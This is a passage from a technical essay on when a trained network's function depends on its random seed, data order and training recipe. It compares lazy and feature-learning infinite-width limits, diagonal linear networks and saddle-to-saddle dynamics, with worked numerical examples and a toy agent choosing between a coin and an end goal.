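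This argument does not depend on the order of the examples. Full-batch descent, shuffled small batches and momentum (which carries over part of the previous step) all build their updates from the same gradients, so if they bring the loss to zero, they end at the same weights. Every example has zero error at those weights, so no batch produces a gradient that would move them. The learning rate doesn't affect the final weights either, as long as the steps are small enough for training to converge. Adam, a popular optimizer, rescales the step for each weight separately. Its updates are therefore not combinations of the training gradients, and it can end at different weights that also have zero loss.

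### When order matters again

The argument requires training to keep using every example until all of them fit. Suppose we instead train on the examples one after another. Take the two inputs 60 degrees apart, with label 1 for input 1 and label 0 for input 2, and a network whose output starts at zero.

Fitting input 1 first raises its output to 1 and the output at input 2 to 0.471. Fitting input 2 next, without revisiting input 1, lowers the output at input 2 by 0.471, which also lowers the output at input 1 by 0.471 × 0.471 = 0.222, to 0.778. In the reverse order, fitting input 2 changes nothing because its output is already 0. Fitting input 1 then raises the output at input 2 to 0.471, where it stays.

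| Training | Output at input 1 (label 1) | Output at input 2 (label 0) | Output at a new input, 60° from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Input 1, then input 2 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Input 2, then input 1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

All three rows use the same kernel, and their results differ even at infinite width. Repeated passes over the data bring them together. Each further round of fitting input 1 and then input 2 multiplies the remaining error at input 1 by 0.222, so the output there rises from 0.78 to 0.95 and then 0.99. The function approaches the one from joint training at every input, including the new one. The order of the data therefore stops mattering after many shuffled passes, but it can still matter after a single pass.

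When training happens in stages, the formula for f∞ applies to each stage, with the function from the previous stage in place of f₀. Whether an early stage affects the final function depends on which inputs later stages use. If the first stage fits input 1 to the wrong label and the second fits it to the right one, the second completely overwrites the first, because both move the weights along the same gradient. If the first stage uses inputs that later stages leave out, part of its effect remains.

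The commenter who saw no path dependence in the lazy model inferred that it would have trouble with fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained network on new data. A lazy network carries its earlier training into the next stage as its starting function, but that training can't improve the kernel to make later examples generalize better.

### Stopping early and cross-entropy loss

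So far we have assumed that training runs until the fit is perfect. If it stops earlier, the network will have learned some parts of the function more fully than others. For the two inputs trained together, the error splits into a shared part, which is the same at both inputs, and a difference, which has opposite signs. In units where K(x, x) = 1, the shared part shrinks at rate 1 + 0.471 and the difference at rate 1 − 0.471, nearly three times more slowly. Suppose the network starts from zero output and training stops when a network trained on only one example would have covered 63% of the distance to its label. The network has then learned 77% of the shared part and 41% of the difference, so its outputs are 0.59 and 0.18 for the inputs labelled 1 and 0.

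In general, each component of the error shrinks exponentially at a rate given by an eigenvalue of G. These rates can differ widely. For 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found a largest eigenvalue 42 times the second largest, with a corresponding component that was almost constant across images. They see this as an argument for early stopping, since the slow components tend to be the noisy ones. But stopping early makes the learned function depend on the training time. It also leaves some of f₀ in place at the training inputs, and it brings back some dependence on batch order, because the weights haven't yet reached the values that every order eventually leads to.

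Cross-entropy loss is still convex in the weights of a linearized network, and the updates are still combinations of training gradients. But the equations no longer have a closed-form solution, so Lee and colleagues solve them numerically. Training also has no endpoint, because this loss never reaches its minimum.

This can make the seed matter less as training continues. If the single training input is now labelled "positive" and training has raised its output to F, the output at the second input is 0.471 F plus the same residue as before, with the same standard deviation of 0.81. At F = 5, which corresponds to 99.3% confidence on the training example, the mean is 2.36, and the sign is wrong for only about 0.2% of seeds. The first term has grown while the residue has stayed the same size. But the growth slows, and going from F = 5 to F = 10 takes roughly 150 times as long as reaching 5 did.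 At an input opposite the training input, the kernel is zero, so the output is only the residue, and its sign is equally likely to be positive or negative however long training runs.

When there are several examples and some setting of the weights separates the classes, the growing part of a linear classifier's weights eventually points in the direction that separates the classes by the widest margin, wherever the weights started. Networks of finite width may not follow their linearization that far into training. Lee and colleagues found that if a network and its linearization had already drifted apart early in training, as happened in their narrower networks, the gap could become much worse later.

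### Averaging out and erasing

Two networks trained from different seeds can learn similar functions for two reasons. The randomness may average out, because so many independent weights contribute that every draw gives nearly the same total. Alternatively, training may lead different starting points to the same function.

In the lazy limit, the kernel is the same across seeds because its randomness averages out. Training erases the initial function only at the training inputs, where the outputs come to match the labels, because it can move the weights in only a limited number of directions. For a linearized network with one output, 128 examples allow at most 128 independent directions. The networks that Lee and colleagues trained on 128 examples had over 134 million weights between their hidden layers alone. In every direction orthogonal to those that training can change, the weights keep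 their initial values exactly. Any shift in the initial weights along one of these orthogonal directions therefore remains in full after training, and it affects the output at every input whose gradient has a component in that direction. In the 60-degree example, 78% of the squared length of the gradient at the second input lies outside the one direction that training can change.

Agreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence that the learned function doesn't depend on what happened earlier in training. An infinitely wide network with zero initial output learns the same function for every seed, but training it in the two orders in the table above gives predictions of 0.25 and 0.47 at the same new input. An experimenter who varied only the seed would find no path dependence. Hebbar and Hubinger expected variance across runs and sensitivity to early interventions to occur together, but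 this network is sensitive to the order of training and has no variance across seeds.

Weight decay can erase the initial function, as it did for the two-weight agent. In a wide network, however, it has to shrink the initial weights substantially to do so, which changes the kernel. Halving every weight in the two-layer network, for example, cuts the kernel to a quarter, so the network is no longer lazy. A penalty on the distance from θ₀ would avoid this problem, but it would preserve the initial function.

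## Infinite-width networks that learn features

The lazy limit idealizes the network as both infinitely wide and linear in its weights, but either property can hold without the other. A large output multiplier makes even a network of width one nearly linear, and a different output scaling lets an infinitely wide network learn features. We can therefore use infinitely wide networks that learn features to tell which of the earlier results come from width and which from linearity.

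### Dividing by N

Take the two-layer ReLU network again, but divide the sum by N instead of √N:

f(x) = (1/N) Σⱼ bⱼ σ(aⱼ · x)

At N = 10,000 the initial output is now about 0.01 in size instead of 1. Under the lazy scaling, weight changes of about 0.01 were enough to fit a target of 1, but with this scaling, changes of that size move the output by only about 0.01. To fit the target, typical weights have to change by an amount of order 1, about as large as their initial values, at any width. The gradient for each weight also carries a factor of 1/N, so the learning rate has to grow in proportion to N or training would stall. This is called the mean-field scaling, a term from the physics of many interacting particles.

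Without the nonlinearity, one can solve the case of a single training input by hand. If the output is given an extra factor of 1/γ and the learning rate is adjusted to match, the equations derived in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) imply that, at infinite width, the kernel grows by a factor of √(1 + γ²f²) as the output rises from 0 to f. For a target of 1, the kernel grows by 0.5% at γ = 0.1, by 41% at γ = 1 and about tenfold at γ = 10. Changing γ therefore moves the network between lazy training and feature learning while its width stays infinite.

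The kernel also starts to reflect the labels, which a lazy kernel can't do. For example, two perpendicular training inputs of length 1, still with linear units and γ = 1, start out with uncorrelated hidden representations. The formulas of Bordelon and Pehlevan give a final correlation of 0.27 if both labels are 1, and −0.27 if the labels are 1 and −1.

### A network as a distribution over units

Since the output is an average over units, swapping two units changes nothing. All that matters is how many units have which weights. As N grows, one can therefore replace the list of units by a distribution ρ over the weights θ = (a, b) of a single unit. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, worked out how this distribution moves during training. For squared loss, and leaving out a factor for the learning rate, their equation is

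∂ρ/∂t = ∇ · (ρ ∇Ψ), with Ψ(θ; ρ) = E[(f(x) − y) · b σ(a · x)]

Here E is an average over the data, and Ψ multiplies the network's current error on each input by the output of a unit with weights θ. Each unit moves in the direction that lowers its Ψ, and the equation describes how the density of units changes as they move. Units affect each other only through the network's output f. Once enough units respond to some pattern in the data, the error there shrinks, which weakens the gradient on the remaining units.

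This equation is deterministic. The seed determines where each unit starts, but with infinitely many units the starting distribution is the initialization distribution the engineer chose. *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) proves for a broad class of such models that the limiting flow exists and is unique for a given starting distribution. The trained function is therefore the same for every seed. *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks* (Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, 2018) reaches the same limit and writes it in terms of outputs. The resulting equation has the same form as the earlier one for df/dt, but its kernel changes as ρ changes.

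The effect of the random order of the examples averages out too. Mei and colleagues analysed training that uses each example once, in random order, and let the step size go to zero as the width grew. Each short stretch of training then contains a representative sample of the data. A systematic change in the data during training, such as starting with blurred images, doesn't average out.

Training in this limit can get stuck even though the loss is convex as a function of ρ, because units can't jump from one place to another. Chizat and Bach proved that if the flow converges, it converges to a global minimum, provided that the initial units are spread widely enough and the network's output scales in a suitable way with its weights.

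When such conditions don't hold, the training recipe can determine the outcome, even at infinite width. Mei and colleagues trained networks of 800 units to distinguish two clouds of points with the same centre but different spreads. They used an activation function that rises and falls, which violates the assumptions of their convergence theorem, and tried two sizes of initial weights. One size led to a low error and the other to a high error, as the deterministic equation predicted.

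### Deep networks and the dichotomy theorem

In a deeper network, N × N matrices connect the hidden layers, and the engineer must choose how the initial weights and the learning rate change with width. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* covers the usual choices with a family of exponents. The weights of layer l are N^(−aₗ) times trainable numbers that start with standard deviation N^(−bₗ), and the learning rate is proportional to N^(−c).

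Yang and Hu compute a single number r from these exponents. Training changes the activations in the last hidden layer by an amount of order N^(−r). If r is negative, the activations grow without bound as the network widens. The usual lazy scaling has r = ½. If r = 0, the features change by the same order at any width.

Yang and Hu proved that every stable and nontrivial choice of exponents gives a limit in which either the features change or the network follows a fixed kernel, but not both. "Stable" means that activations and outputs don't blow up, and "nontrivial" means that the function changes at all. The proof covers fully connected networks with tanh or a smoothed ReLU, trained for a number of steps that doesn't grow with the width. Some condition on the nonlinearity is necessary, because the features of a two-layer linear network can change while its kernel stays fixed if only the first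 layer is trained.

The theorem classifies exponents, so it does not imply that real networks must be fully lazy or fully feature-learning. A network with r = 0 and a small γ is nearly lazy, and a network with r = ½ can still learn features noticeably at the widths people use.

Among the feature-learning choices, Yang and Hu recommend the maximal update parameterization, or μP, which lets every layer change as much as it can without diverging. Output weights start at size 1/N instead of 1/√N, hidden matrices keep their usual 1/√N, and the layers' learning rates change to match. With a single hidden layer, μP is equivalent to the mean-field scaling. Under the PyTorch library's default scaling, the largest stable learning rate shrinks as 1/N, and the limit is lazy.

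Yang and Hu also show that in every feature-learning limit of this family, the initial output is zero at all inputs and the function stays deterministic throughout training. The lazy limit keeps a random initial function unless someone subtracts it, so at infinite width only the lazy network can depend on its seed.

### Computing the changing kernels

The distribution over units is harder to follow in a deep network, because each unit receives input from all N units of the layer below through random weights. Bordelon and Pehlevan handle this with dynamical mean-field theory, a method from the physics of disordered systems. They replace the weights with averages over the units of a layer. One kind of average measures how similar the layer's activations are for input x at time t and input x′ at time s, and another measures the same similarity for the gradients backpropagated through the layer.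 Together these averages determine the neural tangent kernel at every moment, and hence the network's outputs.

Each unit's input is then the sum of two parts. The first comes from the initial weights and is a random draw from a Gaussian whose covariance is the similarity kernel of the layer below. The second is γ times the accumulated effect of the updates so far. As γ goes to zero, the second part disappears and the network approaches the lazy limit.

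There is a circularity here, because the kernels determine how units behave, and the kernels are themselves averages over units. Bordelon and Pehlevan resolve it by iteration:

1. Guess the kernels for the whole of training.
2. Use them to simulate the histories of many individual units.
3. Average over these units to get new kernels.
4. Repeat until the kernels stop changing.

The random draws in this procedure describe how units differ within one network. The resulting kernels are the same for every seed.

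In a test on ten images, the kernels of real networks with three hidden layers matched the prediction almost perfectly at widths of about 500 and above. The derivation relies on heuristic physics techniques and isn't a full proof, though at γ = 1 it recovers the limit that Yang and Hu derived rigorously. The prediction also takes a lot of computation, which grows with the cube of the number of examples and the cube of the number of time steps.

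So a feature-learning limit is predictable in a weaker sense than a lazy one. Kernel regression predicts the lazy limit from only the initial kernel, the labels and the initial function. The mean-field calculation has to follow the entire training history, which is close to what Hebbar and Hubinger meant by inductive bias without a closed form.

*Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) showed that when an infinitely wide feature-learning network trained with weight decay converges, its final function is a kernel regression, as in lazy training, but with the kernel that training has produced. In the paper's experiment with two-layer networks of width 5,000 and 300 images, this formula matched the network trained with weight decay but not the one trained without it. The training path may still matter, because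 the formula requires the final kernel, and different paths might lead to different kernels.

### What width removes and what linearity removes

In both kinds of infinite-width limit, the sequence of data and the training recipe determine the learned function, apart from the initial function that a lazy network keeps. The seed has no other effect because the randomness of the initial weights averages out over many units, whether or not the features change. If the network is also linear in its weights, as in the lazy limit, the order of the data doesn't matter either, because only one reachable setting of the weights fits all the data.

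The table assumes squared loss, updates built directly from training gradients, and training that revisits every example until all of them fit.

| | Lazy | Feature-learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Seed matters, through the kernel and the initial function. Order doesn't. | Seed matters. Order can matter. |
| **Wide** | Seed matters only through the initial function. Order doesn't. | Seed doesn't matter. Order can matter. |

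The recipe can matter in all four cases. The bottom right cell is the most interesting for path dependence. Agreement between seeds there doesn't rule out dependence on order, just as it doesn't for a lazy network whose initial output is zero.

Training order can matter in infinite-width networks that learn features, because the current function does not determine what the network will learn next. In an example from Yang and Hu, a freshly initialized μP network outputs zero everywhere, and so does a network in which extreme early training has switched off all the ReLU units. The next training step changes the first network but not the second. This can't happen in the lazy limit, where the next change depends only on the current outputs, the data and a fixed kernel.

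The same difference appears in transfer learning, where engineers keep the hidden layers of a trained network and train a new output layer on another task. Yang and Hu show that in the lazy limit the earlier training has no effect, because the features are still those of a random network. Under μP it can have a large effect.

Two things complicate the table. The first is that networks can learn almost the same function and still make different decisions. Suppose a wide linear network with the mean-field scaling replaces the two-weight coin agent, and its two inputs are "coin" and "end". In the infinite-width limit nothing distinguishes these inputs, so training gives each a score of exactly ½. At finite width the two scores differ slightly, with a standard deviation of 1.57/√N, or about 0.016 for N = 10,000. The learned functions are therefore almost identical across seeds. But the agent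 acts on whichever score is higher, so it goes for the coin with half of the seeds and for the end with the other half. More width makes the gap smaller without changing these odds. An exact tie is a special case, and if the data or the architecture favours one feature by much more than 1/√N, nearly every seed gives the same goal.

The other complication is that some training methods make the end state independent of the path. Mei and colleagues studied two-layer networks trained with steps that also shrink the weights slightly and add random noise to them. They proved that, under smoothness conditions, the distribution of units in the infinite-width limit converges to the same end state from almost any starting distribution. The effects of initialization and early training, including any features learned early, therefore eventually disappear. But their proof suggests that the time this takes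 can grow exponentially with the number of weights per unit.

### Seed differences at finite width

Averages over N independent units usually have errors of order 1/√N, so the functions learned from different seeds should differ by about that much. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden derived this for two-layer mean-field networks. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues tested it in deeper networks in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2020). They trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers to sort pictures of clothing into two groups, using different widths and varying the output multiplier α over eleven orders of magnitude. The product α√N determined whether a network was lazy or learned features.

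In both regimes, the variance of the outputs over 20 seeds fell as 1/N, so the typical difference between seeds fell as 1/√N. Making the differences ten times smaller therefore takes a hundred times the width. The exception was an extremely small multiplier, where the variance blew up and the networks performed badly. (Small initial outputs can amplify randomness.)

Geiger and colleagues also averaged the outputs of the 20 networks and found that the error of this average hardly depended on width. They argue that wide networks do better than narrow ones within a given regime mainly because they are less noisy.

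These measurements support the table, but they have limits. The researchers subtracted each network's initial function, which removed the part of the lazy network's randomness that doesn't shrink with width. They also measured disagreement on test images from the same dataset as the training images. Networks trained from different seeds could disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, where the training data constrain the function less. The measurements also don't cover ImageNet classifiers or language models, which would need separate tests.

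Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023) extended their theory to finite widths in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* to calculate these differences. In the lazy regime, each seed has a slightly different kernel that stays fixed. In the feature-learning regime, differences in the kernel cause differences in the errors, which feed back into the kernel. In two-layer networks, this feedback reduces the differences between seeds. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained 1,000 tanh networks of width 256 on a single example. At the training input, the differences between seeds rose and then vanished as the networks fitted the label. At a test input, the differences persisted but were smaller when feature learning was stronger.

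In linear networks of depth four, random differences accumulated from layer to layer, and stronger feature learning produced larger peaks in the variation between seeds during training. But the final variation in the kernel, relative to the kernel's size, was still smaller with stronger feature learning.

Narrow networks also differ from wide ones by more than random noise. When Bordelon and Pehlevan trained convolutional networks (a standard design for images) on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the narrow ones learned more slowly even after averaging over eight seeds. This seems to conflict with Geiger and colleagues' finding that width hardly affects the average. The two experiments used different architectures and data, though, and Geiger and colleagues trained until every example fitted, which would hide a difference in speed. Either way, averaging many narrow networks isn't a safe substitute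 for training a wide one.

### Long training

The proofs usually hold training time fixed while the width goes to infinity. This matters because small differences between seeds can grow during training. Mei and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between a network of width N and the infinite-width limit. The bound shrinks roughly as 1/√N but grows exponentially with training time, and they don't expect to improve on this in general because the theorem has to cover unstable cases.

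Suppose the difference between two runs with different seeds starts at 1/√N, where N is the network's width, and grows as e^t. It reaches order one at t = 4.6 for N = 10,000 and at t = 6.9 for N = 1,000,000, so making the network a hundred times wider delays this by 2.3 units of time. If training time grows faster than log N, the deterministic limit might then be a poor predictor of the run from any particular seed.

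Differences can also shrink during training. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden give conditions under which they fall from order 1/√N to order 1/N if training runs for much longer than log N. But the loss in their analysis covers every possible input, so the target determines the whole function and training can correct any deviation from it. Training makes no such correction where the data don't determine the behaviour, as in the coin example.

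A large learning rate can make the kernel grow until training is barely stable, after which the kernel oscillates. In a two-layer example with one training input, Bordelon and Pehlevan found that the infinite-width equations still remained accurate and that the variation between seeds decreased.

Lauditi and colleagues relax the condition on time by following infinitely wide networks to convergence. But for gradient flow with weight decay, they take width to infinity before time. Their result describes where the infinitely wide network ends up. It does not establish how wide a finite network must be to stay close to it for that long.

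### Deep networks

The limits so far also assume that the network is much wider than it is deep, because otherwise even the initial kernel varies between seeds. For fully connected ReLU networks with the lazy scaling, Hanin and Nica studied the ratio of the average squared kernel value at a single input to the square of the average value. This ratio would be 1 if the kernel were the same for every seed, but they proved that it grows as exp(5L/N) for depth L and width N, up to constant factors.

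Roughly speaking, the signal passes through L random layers, and each layer multiplies the signal's size by a slightly random factor. The exponential is 1.05 when L = 10 and N = 1,000, but 148 when L = N = 100. If depth and width grow in proportion, the kernel stays random however large the network becomes.

Such a network isn't lazy in the usual sense either. Hanin and Nica calculated the average relative change in the kernel during the first training step and found that it grows as L²/(N N₀) times the same exponential, where N₀ is the number of inputs. A deep network can therefore learn some features under a scaling that would make a shallow one lazy. Hanin and Nica note that training these networks is numerically unstable unless L/N is fairly small, and that typical convolutional networks are much wider than they are deep.

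For residual networks, recent work has largely removed the condition that width must outpace depth, using an extension of μP that multiplies each layer's correction by 1/√L, where L is the depth. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (Yao, Wu and Gao, 2025) proves that before training, the mean-square gap between such a network of width N and its limit is at most of order 1/N + 1/L, so more depth brings the network closer to the limit.

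Training is harder to analyse because the same weights carry signals forward and gradients backward, which correlates the two. This correlation fades with width before training, but part of it remains at infinite width during training. Yao and colleagues show that the remaining part fades with depth, then prove convergence to a feature-learning limit, assuming certain quantities don't degenerate. Their CIFAR-10 results are consistent with the theorem, with an error that still declines as 1/N + 1/L after 30 passes through the data. The theorem covers residual blocks with a single layer of weights, which are simpler than Transformer blocks.

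### When the data grow too

The assumption that the data set stays fixed as the width N grows is perhaps the furthest from practice, since large networks usually train on far more examples than they have units in a layer. Bordelon and Pehlevan studied its effect in a two-layer linear network with P orthogonal training examples. Each example adds its own random error, and the total variance of the training outputs grows as P/N. Their approximation breaks down once P is comparable to N.

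The behavior beyond that point is less settled. Lauditi and colleagues describe several Bayesian analyses in which data and width grow in proportion. According to these analyses, the average prediction is then the same as in the lazy limit, but its variance depends on P/N. Lauditi and colleagues themselves hold the data fixed as the width grows, and find that the lazy limit describes their feature-learning networks poorly. These results don't contradict each other because they concern different limits, but they show that calling a network "infinitely wide" is incomplete without stating what else is growing. Bordelon and Pehlevan left open how feature learning unfolds during training when data and width grow together.

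A large data set doesn't necessarily require a very wide network if the network sees each example only once. In the linear model of Bordelon and Pehlevan, the variance under training on fresh examples grows as D/N, where D is the number of input dimensions, instead of P/N. The bound of Mei and colleagues likewise requires a width well above the number of weights per unit and doesn't directly limit the number of examples. For a language model that passes through its data about once, the number of training examples may therefore be the wrong quantity to compare with the width. But it isn't obvious what should replace D, because both results concern two-layer networks, and most layers in a Transformer receive inputs whose dimension grows with the width.

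## How feature learning lets the path shape the outcome

Feature learning allows the order of training to matter but doesn't guarantee that it will. One very small network learns features and depends heavily on its initialization scale, yet under gradient flow it ends at the same function whatever the order of its data. This happens because the network satisfies a condition that most ordinary networks violate.

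### A feature-learning network with an exact solution

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a network that computes a linear function of its inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, but builds each coefficient from two trainable weights:

wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²

This is called a diagonal linear network because each input has its own weights. Every u and v starts at the same value a, so the initial output is zero. The output is linear in x but not in the weights, which is enough for features to change. The output's gradient with respect to uᵢ is 2uᵢxᵢ, so later training steps have a larger effect on inputs whose weights have grown.

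Suppose the only training example is x = (1, 2) with label 2. Any coefficients with w₁ + 2w₂ = 2 fit it. Let r be the current error, f(x) − 2. Under gradient flow on the squared loss,

duᵢ/dt = −2r xᵢ uᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = 2r xᵢ vᵢ

Each weight changes in proportion to its own size, so it grows or shrinks exponentially. If c stands for −4 times the error accumulated over the run, then uᵢ² = a²e^(cxᵢ) and vᵢ² = a²e^(−cxᵢ), and subtracting gives

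wᵢ = 2a² sinh(c xᵢ)

The requirement w₁ + 2w₂ = 2 then fixes c.

When a is large, c is tiny and sinh(cxᵢ) is close to cxᵢ, so the coefficients are proportional to the inputs. This gives the lazy solution (0.4, 0.8), the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. When a is small, c has to be large. The second coefficient grows like e^(2c) and the first only like e^c, so nearly all the weight goes to the second input. The limit is (0, 1), the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values.

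| a | w₁ | w₂ | Growth of the kernel along the second input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.800 | none |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 | 48-fold |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 | 5,000-fold |

All four networks fit the training example exactly. Their predictions at the new input (1, 0), which equal w₁, range from 0.01 to 0.40, so they depend strongly on the recipe.

It is also a predictable one. For any number of examples, Woodworth and colleagues proved that if gradient flow fits the data, it reaches the fit that minimizes

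Σᵢ a² q(wᵢ/a²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

This function is close to z²/4 for small z, which leads to the Euclidean norm, and grows like |z| log |z| for large z, which leads to the sum of absolute values. So the inductive bias has a closed form even though the network learns features. A lazy network ends at the fitting weights nearest to its starting point, but this network doesn't follow that rule exactly, since applying it to the u's and v's gives a similar but different function.

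The two ends of the range generalize very differently. If only a few of d inputs matter and the inputs are random, the number of examples needed grows like log d for the small-a solution and is proportional to d for the lazy solution.

A random seed would also vary the relative sizes of the initial weights. Let the first input's weights start at 2a and the second's at a. For large a, the solution becomes (1, 0.5) instead of (0.4, 0.8), so the prediction at (1, 0) is 1 instead of 0.4. For a = 0.01, the prediction is 0.04 instead of 0.01, and Woodworth and colleagues proved that the effect disappears as a goes to zero. They saw something similar in ReLU networks with one input and 10,000 units. Networks with small initial weights joined the training points by straight lines whatever the balance between the two layers, but with large initial weights the balance changed the shape of the curve.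 In these cases feature learning reduces the dependence on the initial weights.

Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023) point out in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* that this needs all the initial weights to shrink at the same rate. If the first input's weights start at 0.01 and the second's at 0.01³, the endpoint is almost exactly (2, 0), and the prediction at (1, 0) is 2.

### Why the order drops out

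With several examples, a useful quantity to track is mᵢ = arcsinh(wᵢ/2a²), which equals cxᵢ in the one-example case. Under gradient flow, each training example changes m only by adding some multiple of its own input vector, so m is always a linear combination of the training inputs, whatever the sequence of examples.

Only one such combination fits all the data. If there were two, their coefficients w would give the same outputs on every training input, so the difference between the w's would be perpendicular to every training input, and hence to the difference between the m's. But wᵢ rises whenever mᵢ rises, so the two differences have the same sign in every coordinate and can't be perpendicular unless both are zero.

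The argument is the same as for lazy training, with m in place of the weights. Optimization theorists call this procedure mirror descent, in which the gradient updates a transformed copy of the coefficients instead of the coefficients themselves. As in the lazy case, training has to keep using every example until the model fits them all.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, worked out when a model has this property. Treat each coefficient wᵢ as a function of all the trainable weights, with gradient ∇wᵢ and matrix of second derivatives ∇²wᵢ. The parameterization is commuting if

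∇²wⱼ ∇wᵢ − ∇²wᵢ ∇wⱼ = 0

for every pair i and j, at all weights. In plainer terms, moving the weights along ∇wᵢ for some time and then along ∇wⱼ leads to the same place as doing these in the opposite order. Under some regularity conditions, gradient flow with a commuting parameterization is mirror descent in continuous time. This holds even if the loss changes during the run, and the transformation depends only on the parameterization and the initial weights. The diagonal network passes easily, because w₁ and w₂ have no weights in common.

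Shared weights are the usual reason the condition fails. In the simplest matrix factorization, for example, two weights p and q give the model the coefficients p², pq and q². Increasing p² rescales p and leaves q unchanged. Increasing pq makes each weight grow at a rate proportional to the other, which mixes them. Suppose the weights start at (p, q) = (1, 0), one step doubles p, and the other mixes the weights for a time of ln 2. Doubling first gives (2.5, 1.5), while mixing first gives (2.5, 0.75), so q² is 2.25 in one order and 0.56 in the other.

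Layers that multiply full matrices mix weights in this way, and Li, Wang and colleagues proved that gradient flow on matrix factorization is not mirror descent in general. If a network fails the condition, the theory no longer guarantees that it reaches the same endpoint in different orders, though it may still do so in many orders for some data sets.

### Finite steps and batch noise

When training takes steps of finite size, even the diagonal network's final solution depends on the path. Under gradient flow, the product uᵢvᵢ stays at a² because one factor grows at the same relative rate as the other shrinks. A step of size η multiplies uᵢ by 1 − 2ηgᵢ and vᵢ by 1 + 2ηgᵢ, where gᵢ is the loss gradient for wᵢ, so it multiplies the product by 1 − 4η²gᵢ². The network gradually behaves as if it had started from smaller weights, and how much smaller depends on every gradient along the way.

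In the example above, with a = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, full-batch descent ends near (0.129, 0.935) instead of (0.097, 0.952). The effective starting scale falls from 0.1 to about 0.08 for the first input and 0.02 for the second, whose gradients are twice as large. The larger drop puts the second input at a disadvantage and makes the solution less sparse.

Even and colleagues proved the general version for gradient descent on the full data or on small batches. If training converges to a fit, the endpoint minimizes nearly the same function as before, but with an effective initialization that depends on the whole trajectory. The step sizes and the particular batches therefore affect the learned function. In an experiment with 20 examples and 30 inputs, only three of which mattered, larger steps lowered the test error of stochastic gradient descent and raised that of full-batch descent.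 *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* had earlier reached a similar conclusion with a continuous-time model of the noise, in which the noise acts like a smaller initialization scale and produces sparser solutions.

Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, extended the analysis to diagonal networks of any depth and bounded the disturbance in terms of the step sizes. The disturbance vanishes as the step sizes go to zero, so in these networks batch order adds a correction that a smaller learning rate can reduce, whereas in a linearized network this effect is absent.

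### Features that arrive one at a time

With small initial weights, training starts close to the point where all weights are zero. The gradient is zero there, but the loss falls in some directions, so the point is a saddle rather than a minimum. The network stays near it until some combination of weights has grown large enough to noticeably change the output.

In the example with input (1, 2), the error stays near −2 early on, so w₁ grows like e^(8t) and w₂ like e^(16t). By the time w₂ is close to 1, w₁ has only reached about a, so a twofold difference in growth rate leaves w₁ tiny compared with w₂. With more inputs, the loss curve becomes a staircase, with a long plateau before the network learns each new feature. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

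Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, computed the full sequence of jumps that training makes in two-layer diagonal networks in the limit of vanishing initial weights. In one example, only (−0.2, 2) fits the data exactly. Training jumps from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0), then to (0, 1.6), and then to the fit. The first coefficient becomes positive, returns to zero, and then becomes negative. So learning in steps doesn't by itself make the outcome depend on the path. The network can discard an early feature, and Pesme and Flammarion proved that it still ends at the exact fit whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values.

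The seed starts to matter when two features are about equally useful. Suppose the coin agent has a network of this kind, "coin" and "end" are equally strong inputs, and their coefficients must sum to 1. The initial weights are 0.011 for the coin and 0.010 for the end. In the two-layer network, both coefficients grow at the same relative rate, so they finish at 0.55 and 0.45, the same split as in the lazy regime.

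With three layers, wᵢ is essentially uᵢ³, and each uᵢ grows at a rate proportional to uᵢ², so 1/uᵢ falls at the same speed for both. These reciprocals start at about 91 and 100. When the first has fallen to 1, the second is still near 10, which makes u₂ about 0.1 and its cube about 0.001. The initial 10% difference between u₁ and u₂ has therefore produced a split of 0.999 to 0.001 between w₁ and w₂. At a large initialization scale, the same 10% difference would produce a split of only 0.59 to 0.41.

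A network can even favour the input with the weaker signal if that input's weights start larger. For the input (1, 2), Woodworth and colleagues showed that equal small starting weights lead towards (0, 1) at any depth. But if the first input's weights start three times as large as the second's, a three-layer network ends close to (2, 0), however small all the starting weights are. So the relative sizes of the starting weights stop mattering as the weights shrink only in two-layer networks.

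Fully connected networks are harder to analyse. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) studied how these networks leave the saddle at zero. Once the weights line up with an escape direction, they grow exponentially in a two-layer network and faster than exponentially in a deeper one, until the outputs are no longer small. Along the fastest escape direction, the later layers are nearly rank one, so almost everything they pass on lies along a single direction. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that training then visits further saddles, adding directions gradually.

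*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar conjecture for deep linear networks and proves a result about the part of training between the first two saddles. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes the full sequence in deeper networks as an open problem. Width also matters, because an infinitely wide mean-field network starts from the same averages for every seed and so has no chance initial advantage to amplify.

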